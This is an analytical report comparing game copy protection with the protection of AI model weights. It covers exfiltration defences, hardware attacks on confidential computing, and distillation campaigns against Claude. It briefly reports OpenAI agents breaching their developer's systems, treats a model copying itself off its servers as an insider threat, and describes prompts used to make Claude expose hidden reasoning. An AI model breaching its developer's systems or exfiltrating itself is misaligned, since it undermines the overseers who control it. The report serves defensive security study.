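| What an attacker can study | The whole locked program | Whatever the network, staff and suppliers expose |
| Cost of a failed attempt | Some time | Possible detection, loss of access and arrest |
| Fixing a flaw | Every customer's machine needs an update | The developer changes its own machines |
| Hardware needed to use a copy | An ordinary PC or console | Powerful AI chips |
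| Strongest likely attackers | Hobbyists and commercial pirates | Intelligence agencies |
| Access on the seller's side | Hardly anyone needs it after release | Researchers and engineers need it every day |
| Result of one success | Lost sales of that game | A permanent copy in somebody else's hands |

The hardware requirement puts off many criminals, who can more easily use a leading model by stealing a paying customer's password. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes a series of such thefts that Google's investigators dealt with in 2026. Some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day, and a few lost $1 million before anyone stopped the intruders. The owner can cancel a stolen password, as with a cloned pay-television card, but stolen weights keep working.

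A game crack that costs $50,000 to make needs hundreds of users to be worthwhile, but stolen weights can be worthwhile to a state that is their only user, as long as it values the model at more than the cost of the theft plus the hardware to run it. RAND also points out that state hacking agencies build tools once and use them on many targets, so one more theft costs them much less than the tools did.

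The developer's other weakness is that its staff need daily access to the weights. A publisher can lock away the unprotected version of a finished game, but AI researchers keep working with a model's weights after release to study the model, improve it and run it for customers. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the developer cut access to a few dozen people at most. Others thought this unnecessary or impossible. Developers can partly reconcile security with daily work by letting staff use the weights only through software that doesn't let them copy the file.

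### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND sorted 38 ways of attacking weights into nine groups. Four of the groups are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials such as passwords, breaking the access controls, and going around them, for example by finding a forgotten copy on a less secure machine. The other five are attacks specific to AI, indirect access such as eavesdropping, physical access, attacks through suppliers, and pressure on people through bribes or threats.

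Strong defences against one group of attacks don't make up for weak defences against another. A developer with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed technician. RAND also warned that some attacks take fewer resources than many security specialists realise, citing a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

RAND asked 32 experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack method against an average technology company. Eight methods were probably out of reach for everyone below state hackers, so a developer that prepares only for criminals leaves itself open to states using those methods. The scores are rough because most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the methods.

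RAND also drew up a list of measures for each of its five security levels:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Two-step logins; regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled staff | Copy-resistant software for using the weights; two independent layers of defence |
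| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels therefore rest on judgement. Nobody has a table of hold times for data centres like the one for games, so a developer that meets every item on the SL4 list can't know how long its defences would last.

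There was overwhelming agreement on the value of confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip using them. In mid-2024 the technology wasn't ready for everyday use with large models, and RAND described SL5 as "currently not possible".

### A draft standard for the top level

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what reaching SL5 would involve. Its authors work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from leading AI developers. This first draft, dated March 2026, concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding they need it.

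The design has an outer network with no connection to the internet, where staff do most of their research. Inside it are "weight enclaves", each in a single building, which hold the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. An enclave runs only code that the developer has tested and signed. Hardware at its boundary limits how much data can leave, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks under guard. Where the outer network links two sites, traffic passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device doesn't expose the data.

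Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to work like the Xbox One's processor, which decrypted games only internally and encrypted them again before they left the chip. They also want the chips to block access from the computer they are plugged into. Current chips fall short of this. Memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depends on the computer's main processor, and chip makers don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. A data centre can at least put guards around its chips, which Microsoft couldn't do for consoles in people's living rooms.

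This level of security would rule out an ordinary public chatbot, because nothing on the network is open to the public. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer whose models have begun to do AI research themselves, which makes them worth more inside the company than as a product. Such a developer would give up some sales for secrecy. A game publisher can't do the same, because it earns nothing from a game it doesn't release.

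Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether any long-distance link can keep out a determined state. If no link can, developers may be unable to train one model across several distant data centres, because they would have to move the necessary data on disks.

### How secure are developers now?

Public estimates of developers' actual security are scarce and mostly date from 2025. In *Security*, a talk given on 30 May that year, Thiergart (2025) guessed from contact with the companies that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind. Some researchers still had weights on their own laptops, which even RAND's SL2 measures forbid.

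Earlier that month, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* had described more than 100 security controls, including early limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorise access to weights. The company introduced them with Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't yet rule out that the model would help people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The controls were mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, a goal close to RAND's definition of SL3. Anthropic did not claim they could stop a leading intelligence agency.

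Nevo was less impressed by the industry's plans. In 2025 Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures for similarly dangerous models. Nevo was judging published commitments, and the companies may do more than they promised.

Nevo thinks developers will underinvest in security unless governments step in. A company that spends heavily on it falls behind rivals that don't, and bears only part of the harm if its weights get out. Game publishers had less of this problem because most of the harm from a crack was their own lost revenue.

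These estimates are about a year and a half old, and developers' security has probably improved since. But security staff now also have to watch the developers' own AI systems. *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, August 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had penetrated the company's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets. Thiergart and colleagues class a model that tries to copy itself off the developer's servers as a kind of insider threat, though their first draft has no measures specifically for it.

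In the summer of 2026, the US standards agency NIST published draft guidance on AI data center security for comment, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein. The draft is voluntary for private companies and leaves staff vetting and building security to a related project.

### Slowing the file down

Their size gives weights a defence that passwords, emails and source code lack. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed capping the total data that can leave the servers. If the cap is low enough, even an attacker who controls every server can't get the weights out in a useful amount of time.

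A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, or eight trillion bits. Sending it takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second, the speed of a good office connection, and about 93 days at one megabit per second.

An attacker can compress the weights before copying them off the servers. Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, estimated that compression designed for theft could make a model up to 16 times smaller with little loss of quality. Ordinary compression has to leave a model quick to run, but a thief can take time to decompress the file after stealing it.

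| Speed available to the thief | Full file | File compressed 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 6 days |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 19 months |

Sixteenfold compression is an upper limit, and a model already stored at one byte per parameter may have less room to shrink. Still, a developer that wants 93 days of safety should plan for compression and cap outgoing data well below one megabit per second.

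Capping outbound data at one megabit per second is difficult for a company with customers. That rate carries around 20,000 English words a second, enough for only about 400 simultaneous chats if each receives 50 words a second. If a popular service sends out a terabyte of text a day, its cap has to be at least 93 megabits per second, and a thief who used all of that capacity could take the model in a day.

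Every customer would lose service that day, so somebody would notice. A careful thief would take perhaps 1% of the traffic and hide it among ordinary answers. Copying the full file would then take 100 days, and copying the compressed one about six. Monitoring therefore has to catch small, steady leaks as well as sudden surges. Anthropic uses both a rate limit and a system that blocks unusual traffic.

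Developers can use compression too. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that ordinary text compresses much more than weights do. If the service in the example compressed its answers tenfold and lowered its cap to match, the careful thief would need about two months instead of six days. The paper also suggests placing a weaker model between customers and the most capable one. The weaker model would ask the stronger one short questions, receive answers of a few bits, and write the full text for the customer.

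The cap has to cover the whole site. If each of 10,000 servers had its own limit of one megabit per second, an attacker who controlled them all could send a ten-thousandth of the model from each and have a full copy in 13 minutes. The cap also has to be in hardware that an intruder on the servers can't reprogram, as Thiergart and colleagues require.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about upload limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging. Judging by the arithmetic, both groups could be right about different products. A cap suits a model that writes short answers for a few hundred researchers, but is far harder to set for a public service that produces pictures and video. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) still calls upload limits one of the simplest and most effective defences.

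A cap on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. It also can't protect the ideas behind a model, because they may fit into a few lines of code or a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues counted 44 ways of stealing such ideas and set out five levels of protection against this, parallel to those for weights. Their main remedy is to divide knowledge so that few people know the whole method. At the higher levels, this could mean restricting where researchers travel and whom they talk to, which would probably slow their work.

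### Leaks and thefts so far

Few leaks or thefts of model weights are publicly known. In October 2022 intruders took source code and models from NovelAI, which sells AI-generated stories and images, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. In February 2023 Meta offered its language model Llama to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download. In January 2024 a compressed model from the French company Mistral appeared online under the name "miqu". Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

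Only the NovelAI case began with a break-in. Meta and Mistral had already given copies to outsiders, so their losses resemble the leak of a film from a reviewer's preview disc. Llama's hold time of about a week would be unremarkable for a PC game. The Meta and Mistral cases are good evidence about weights that outsiders already hold, but little evidence about weights on a server that outsiders can't enter.

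The closest later case involved Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. It discovered a breach on 6 October 2026, in which intruders had used its internal credentials. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts. Fireworks linked the breach to a criminal group. Later that month, intruders reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider.

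The breach shows that weights are only as safe as the least secure company holding a copy. Because the models were unfinished and belonged to customers, it is not evidence that criminals can take a finished model from a leading developer. RAND had listed both routes, stolen credentials and a supplier, two years earlier.

Insiders have taken related secrets. Thiergart's example was a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design, even though Google is one of the companies others look to for good security.

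The list probably leaves out the most serious thefts, if there have been any. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public, and state intruders usually stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. Because criminals tend to sell or publish what they steal, the absence of a known theft is decent evidence that they haven't committed one, but it is weak evidence that states haven't.

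### How long do weights need to stay secret?

A stolen model loses value as rivals catch up, so we can apply the half-life formula for game revenue to it. If the value halves every six months, the weights must stay secret for about 26 months to avoid 95% of the loss, compared with 13 weeks for a game.

How long a model's weights must stay secret depends heavily on the half-life of the model's value. With a half-life of three months, they would have to stay secret for 13 months, and with a half-life of a year, for more than four years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If a model's value fell as fast as the computing power needed to match it, its weights would have to stay secret for nearly three years.

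Open-weight models suggest that weights need to stay secret for a shorter period. In October 2026 CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported researchers' view that China's embrace of such models was closing its gap with the United States. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind the leading closed ones. The value of stealing a closed model drops suddenly to almost nothing once an equally good model is free. If that happens after eight months, keeping the weights secret for eight months prevents nearly all the losses that theft could have caused the developer. But a free model that does as well on public tests may still be worse at the work the thief has in mind, and secrecy would then remain useful for longer.

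The developer still needs strong security after that period ends, because by then it has a newer model to protect. An intruder who stays in the network for two years may collect every model the company trains in that time. In this respect, a developer is more like a console maker than a game publisher.

An old model earns less as customers move to better ones, but if it can help someone make a weapon, it remains just as able to do so. Cheaper hardware will let more people run it each year. Thiergart also noted that whoever holds the weights can remove the safety training that made the model refuse such requests.

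This harm can shrink for other reasons. Software companies may fix the flaws that a model can exploit, or vaccines may improve. If an equally dangerous model is freely available, a theft adds little danger. But none of these has to happen within 26 months, and for some weapons a good defence may never arrive. A developer worried mainly about misuse can't use the commercial half-life to decide when to stop guarding old weights, so it should keep protecting a retired model or delete it.

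### Is securing weights pointless?

Alec Muffett, a security specialist who began working with the Unix operating system in 1985, thinks the effort to secure model weights is misguided. *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, his reply to RAND, cites earlier failed attempts to control Unix's source code, strong encryption, and copied music and films. He considers Unix the closest parallel.

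AT&T owned Unix and let universities see the source code under strict legal terms, which many people ignored. Enthusiasts copied and hoarded the code from about 1975 to about 1995, when Linux became a credible free replacement. Unix sellers then had to compete on openness and quality, but they started too late and most disappeared. Muffett expects the same for closed AI models. He thinks RAND's recommendations would be sensible for protecting a personnel database but are useless for preserving a technological lead. He argues that a developer should instead publish its work widely and keep innovating faster than everyone else.

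He also points out that less than two years after the Llama leak, people were running a 671-billion-parameter model on $1,500 PCs for fun. This weakens the argument that few thieves could use a large model, since one patient person needs far less hardware than a company serving thousands of customers.

The Unix story supports only part of Muffett's conclusion. It is strong evidence that a free substitute can end a developer's advantage, but weak evidence that weights will be stolen. Universities had the Unix source code on their own machines, so it was exposed in the same way as Llama, and its spread doesn't show that files on a guarded server will leak. Linux was a new program, not a leaked copy of Unix. AT&T lost its advantage to this free substitute, which took about twenty years to arrive. Similarly, most of the models that people run at home are ones that their developers chose to publish.

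Substitutes arrive much faster in AI, and his argument is strongest on this point. If secrecy gives a developer only a few months' lead, an expensive security programme may not pay for itself. But RAND was also concerned with misuse and national security, where a few months can matter a great deal, for instance to people repairing software that a new model can attack.

Thiergart addressed a similar objection, that security no longer matters if China has caught up, and replied that rivals at the same level have more reason to sabotage each other. If models are doing most of the research and an enemy secretly damages a developer's model, the developer might never make up the lost time. The guards, isolated networks and staff checks that prevent theft also make this kind of sabotage harder. Publishing the weights would remove the reason to steal them, but it would not protect the copy the developer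 relies on.

A reviewer of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* worried that good security might make a government feel safer racing ahead and less willing to agree to a pause, because it would be confident that nobody could steal its country's models. The reviewer still thought preventing theft was probably worthwhile. Poor security is an unreliable way to slow a race, since a country that expects its models to be stolen could just as easily speed up.

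## What happens when customers hold the model, or only its answers?

Some customers can't use a model that stays on the developer's servers. A car has to recognise a pedestrian in a tunnel with no signal, and privacy law may stop a hospital from sending patient records to an outside company. To serve them, a developer has to put the weights, usually encrypted, on a machine that somebody else owns, just as the publisher of a PC game has to put the game on the player's computer.

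Most customers only send questions and receive answers. They never hold the weights, but they can save the answers and train another model on them.

### Models on phones and in cars

Early phone apps often left their models unprotected. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, searched 46,753 popular apps from American and Chinese app shops and found 1,468 that used machine learning. Of these, 41% did nothing to protect their models. The researchers extracted models from 66% of the apps that did protect them, using fairly simple tools to inspect the apps as they ran. Most of the extracted models were commercial ones for jobs such as recognising faces or bank cards.

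Denuvo spreads its checks throughout a game's code, and a cracker has to deal with all of them. But a model is mostly one large block of numbers that the phone has to decrypt before using. Anyone who can read the phone's memory at that moment gets nearly everything of value.

Irdeto, which owns Denuvo, now also sells protection for AI models. Irdeto's *AI model protection to enable digital rights management* describes ways to tie a model to a particular processor or operating-system version, limit how long or how much a customer uses it, and stop a copied file from running elsewhere. It lists cars, phones, medical devices and games among the intended uses.

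### How a protected chip releases the key

A stronger option is a trusted execution environment, a part of a chip meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. With one of these, the developer can withhold the key to the weights until the client's machine proves which program it is running. This proof is called remote attestation, and a developer could use it as follows:

1. The developer sends the client the encrypted weights and keeps the key on its own server.
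2. The client's machine loads the approved program into the protected area, and the chip calculates a fingerprint of that program.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that its manufacturer has certified.
4. The developer's server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program.
5. If both are correct, the server sends the key to the weights over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.
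6. The program decrypts the weights there and answers the client's questions. The chip encrypts anything it writes to the machine's ordinary memory.

The approved program has no function for exporting the weights. If the client adds one, the fingerprint changes and the server withholds the key.

Large models run mainly on graphics processors, so the protection has to cover those too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes Nvidia's system, in which the graphics processor produces its own attestation report and releases its session keys only after the whole chain of proof has been verified. The hardware also encrypts the links between the main processor and the graphics processors. But *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, notes that it relies on the same assumptions about attackers as Intel's and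 AMD's protection. The protected program on the main processor also fully controls how the graphics processor is set up, so a break in Intel's or AMD's protection can defeat Nvidia's.

Attestation also doesn't show where a machine is. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of the protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can let a client verify a genuine server and then silently divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A developer sending the key to its weights over such a connection could therefore send it to the wrong machine.

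### What physical access gives an attacker

A server's memory sits on separate modules outside the processor, so the machine's owner can put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the two. Encryption is supposed to make this useless, but since 2025 researchers using cheap equipment have shown that it doesn't.

| Attack | Made public | Cost of equipment | Memory type | What the attacker gains |
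|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under €50 | DDR4 (older servers) | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR5 (current servers) | Keys that sign attestation reports |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | DDR5 | On Intel machines, protected memory and forged attestation |

KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers built Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, said the weakness was in the hardware design and had no easy fix. The device worked only on the older memory type.

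In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to current servers. Earlier work had estimated that such a setup would cost around $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand equipment, using tweezers and simple soldering irons.

TEE.fail exploits a shortcut in the encryption, which always produces the same scrambled result when the same data is written to the same place. An eavesdropper can't read the scrambled data but can recognise a value that has appeared before. When an Intel chip signs something, it fills a table with precomputed values and then looks up entries in an order that depends on its secret key. The researchers matched each lookup to an entry seen earlier and so reconstructed the key from a single signature.

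With that key, taken from a fully up-to-date chip, they could sign a report for any program on any machine, including one with no protection. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. In step 4 above, the developer's server would find a valid signature and the right fingerprint, and it would then send the key to the weights to a thief.

Chip makers chose this weaker encryption to protect more memory. Intel's earlier version for PCs guarded against such tricks but covered only 512 megabytes. The server version covers up to a terabyte, about the size of a trillion-parameter model, so large models need the weaker design. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change the encryption in chips already sold. Like the Xbox One's boot ROM, it can be improved only in new hardware.

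DDRop tampers with memory rather than eavesdropping on it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares encrypted memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If someone prevents the owner from writing a new line, the old line is still there and still looks valid. The interposer board makes the memory discard selected writes without the processor detecting it, so the processor keeps using old data that the attacker prepared. An attacker can install the board in minutes and do the rest through software. The $159 covers parts for boards made in batches of ten, but not labour or research.

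On Intel machines, the researchers used this to switch another customer's protected program into debug mode and copy its memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working. They also started their own program, replaced its recorded fingerprint with a trusted program's, and got the chip to sign the false report. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), from the security news site The Hacker News, reports that the first attack worked only in Intel's default mode. The stronger optional mode doesn't prevent the forged fingerprint, which an attacker would need to get a model's key.

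#### Out of scope

Chip makers generally don't promise to stop such attacks. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it had no plans for a fix because its design doesn't cover physical attacks. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and SecurityWeek reported that both companies had said this about Battering RAM.

They do fix attacks that work through software alone. Tom's Hardware reported that in April 2026 AMD released updates for three generations of server chips against an attack called Fabricked. Five months later, *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack on AMD's protection, which corrupted the same internal wiring in a different way. Like Fabricked, it let whoever controlled the server read protected memory and forge attestation reports.

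The chip makers' position makes sense for the usual customer, a company renting space in a guarded data centre. That customer fears hackers and dishonest administrators, and the building keeps most people away from the circuit boards. But a developer that ships weights to a client's own building fears the client, who has the keys to the server room, so the physical attack that the chip makers exclude matters most.

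The high cost per copy that protected the Xbox One doesn't protect model weights either. A thief needs to open only one protected server, because the weights will then run on any suitable hardware.

The published attacks on current servers targeted test machines and blockchain services, not a leading developer's model. However, a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights by observing patterns in encrypted memory. After the TEE.fail attack, some services began checking that a machine is in a known secure building, or accepting only particular processors. A developer with a few dozen business clients could do the same, but a phone maker can't inspect the homes of millions of customers.

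### Selling a model with the licence built in

Some researchers want to put the licence check inside the model. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposed models that anyone could download but that would work properly only with the owner's permission for each question. OML stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal.

Suppose a customer wants an answer to question x. The customer's software calculates a fingerprint of the question, h(x), and sends it to the owner. The owner combines h(x) with a secret key to produce a permission token that is valid only for that question. The customer then enters the question and the token into the downloaded model. The answer is as good as the original model's if the token is valid, and poor otherwise.

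A simple version, in which the program checks the token before running the model, would fail immediately because the customer has the program and can delete the check, as game crackers do. Cheng and colleagues therefore want to build the check so deeply into the model's calculations that removing it would be as hard as training the model again.

Several methods could protect the weights of a model that customers hold. Obfuscation adds almost no computation but offers no guarantee against a determined attacker. A trusted execution environment gives stronger protection, as long as its hardware isn't compromised. Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, rests on well-studied mathematics but makes computation 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. An answer that normally takes one second would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours.

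Even a perfect lock would leak something through the answers. Cheng and colleagues proved that no such scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised questions. They also estimated how many answers an attacker needs to imitate the model:

N ≈ C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here d measures how complex the model is, ε is the error the attacker will accept, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and C is a constant. Halving the acceptable error quadruples the number of answers needed. The formula doesn't account for training time, and nobody knows d precisely for a large language model, so an owner can't use the formula to set an exact limit on how many answers to sell. It does imply that a customer who buys enough answers has the data needed to imitate the model.

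OML 1.0, the system Cheng and colleagues actually built, detects some unauthorised use afterwards but doesn't prevent it. They trained a model to give secret responses to secret questions, which identify the model much as a forensic watermark identifies a leaked film. Companies that host the model agree to put down a deposit and report every use. Inspectors then pose as customers and ask the secret questions. If a host gives the right response but hasn't reported the question, it loses money.

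If a host hides a share α of its use, the chance that it escapes detection after n such questions is (1 − α)ⁿ. A host that hides 5% of its use would escape detection after 100 questions about 0.6% of the time. But in tests, additional training by the host could erase up to about half of the secret responses. If half were erased, the host in this example would escape about 8% of the time.

A model with seven billion parameters held about 1,000 secret pairs without noticeable harm. The method works only if inspectors can reach the service, so they could not question an unlicensed copy that a company runs only for its own staff.

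### Distillation: copying from the answers

Distillation resembles the analog hole, the viewer's ability to record any film as it plays. Even if an AI developer keeps its weights secret, paying customers can still save what the model writes and train another model on it.

The model that provides the answers is called the teacher, and the one that learns from them is the student. Whoever wants a student collects a large set of questions, sends them to the teacher, saves the answers and discards the bad ones. They then train the student to write the same answers, one word at a time. For each answer, the training tries to reduce this number:

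L = −Σ log p(next word | question, words so far)

Here, p is the probability that the student assigned to the word the teacher wrote. A word assigned 50% adds 0.69 to the total, while a word assigned 90% adds only 0.11. Over millions of answers, small adjustments to the student's weights raise the probabilities it assigns to the teacher's words.

The student never receives the teacher's weights, and its own needn't resemble them, because many different sets of weights can produce similar answers. The student may also be smaller or have a different design. It usually does best on the kinds of questions its makers asked the teacher, and it may be much worse than the teacher on others.

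A cracked game is identical to the original apart from the missing lock, and a recorded film contains the whole story. Distillation instead produces a substitute, the student model, whose quality depends on which questions the imitator asks, how many answers it collects and how capable the student was to begin with. The imitator also needs chips and skilled staff. But the finished student is an ordinary file of weights, and if its makers publish it, others can use it without repeating the distillation, just as they can play a cracked game without knowing how to crack it.

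#### Recovering actual weights through questions

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered a small part of the actual weights of commercial models by asking the models questions. They targeted the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next word.

Suppose the internal state is a list of 2,048 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,000 words. Each answer then produces 50,000 scores, but those scores can vary in only 2,048 independent ways. After collecting somewhat more than 2,048 sets of scores, the researchers could count the independent ways, and that count is the width of the model. The same calculation gave them the last layer, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

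"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the last layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. The paper estimates that doing the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. The attack relied on options that let customers raise or lower the odds of chosen words and see some of the resulting probabilities. OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder.

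In a model with a trillion parameters, an internal width of 10,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the last layer would hold a billion parameters, or 0.1% of the total. A thief couldn't run the model with that layer alone. Distillation has been the greater commercial threat because it approximates the whole model.

### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI began complaining about distillation in early 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said that Chinese companies were harvesting their models' abilities, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

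Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused three companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

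The numbers grew sharply over the following months. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accused seven companies. It gave totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
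| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

Part of the growth may come from better detection. The periods also differ, so readers can't use the table to rank the companies by how much they relied on Claude.

Some of the companies did more than send questions. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as its own model's, and saved some of the exchanges for training. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. The forwarded material included Chinese surveillance footage and working passwords from major Chinese companies. The sixth company, SenseTime, bought transcripts from resellers who had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. The seventh,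 MiniMax, set up a shell company that resold access to American models, apparently to collect the exchanges.

The companies used Claude for more than generating answers for their models to imitate. In the campaigns reported in February, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which gave DeepSeek a training signal for its own model. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build training systems and research new model designs.

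*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations in September against Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai. It called distillation the "critical core" of their model development and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. It also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure leaves out the cost of distilled data.

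The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, which can't be right because their developers didn't release them until August and September 2025. This is a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly which model was trained on which answers, but it doesn't disprove that the campaigns happened.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September accusations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The accusers have their own interests. Anthropic competes with these companies and used its February report to argue for restricting exports of AI chips to China. Fortune (2026) also asked where industry standard practice begins, since developers routinely distil their own models.

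The exchange counts are probably the most reliable part, because a developer can count the exchanges on its own servers. Linking accounts to a company takes more inference. Anthropic says it matched technical records to particular companies and sometimes to named staff, and that other firms saw the same activity in some cases.

It is much harder to tell how much the students gained. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant improvements from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. But nobody outside Alibaba can retrain its Qwen model without Claude's answers and compare the two versions. The companies also had capable researchers and methods of their own, so the narrow gap between open-weight and closed models doesn't show how much distillation contributed.

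### Making distillation harder

A developer can first check who its customers are. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the accused companies used resellers that ran thousands of accounts under false identities, often with stolen payment cards. Anthropic now requires suspicious customers to prove their identity and tries to ban all of an organisation's accounts at once. Banning accounts works about as well as disabling a pirate's pay-television cards one at a time. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Account checks also can't stop a company from buying saved transcripts.

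Rate limits make each account less useful. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly three million exchanges a day through just over 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. At that rate, a limit of 100 a day per account would have meant it needed about 30,000 accounts. That would have been harder, but one reseller network that Anthropic described in February already managed more than 20,000. The limit would also have restricted honest businesses that use the model heavily. The three agencies suggest watching for warning signs instead, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance.

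Hiding a model's reasoning is meant to protect the output most useful for copying it. Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a student model learns more from that reasoning than from the answer alone. Claude now shows a summary, and its service gives customers a coded reference in place of the original. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. Another company tried more than 12,000 different requests to find out which would expose the reasoning. Most failed, but it used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

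Anthropic responded in Claude Fable 5.1 by preventing new accounts from editing the text before the reasoning, which had been a common way to expose the reasoning. Like a broadcaster, the developer can change its system for everyone at once, but it can't take back answers that someone has already saved, just as a broadcaster can't erase a film that viewers have recorded.

The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that models trained on those answers learn less. A seller that does this has to be confident in its suspicions, because a customer flagged by mistake would unknowingly pay for worse answers and might base a medical or engineering decision on one.

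Stronger defences at one company can push distillers towards another. Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity answers from Anthropic's Fable model, but gave up after the model's safeguards interfered. It then turned to an older Claude model and a rival American developer's best model because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker. As with weights held by several companies, the least protected supplier limits what the others' defences can achieve. This is partly why Anthropic now shares technical evidence with other developers and cloud companies.

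### What the law can do

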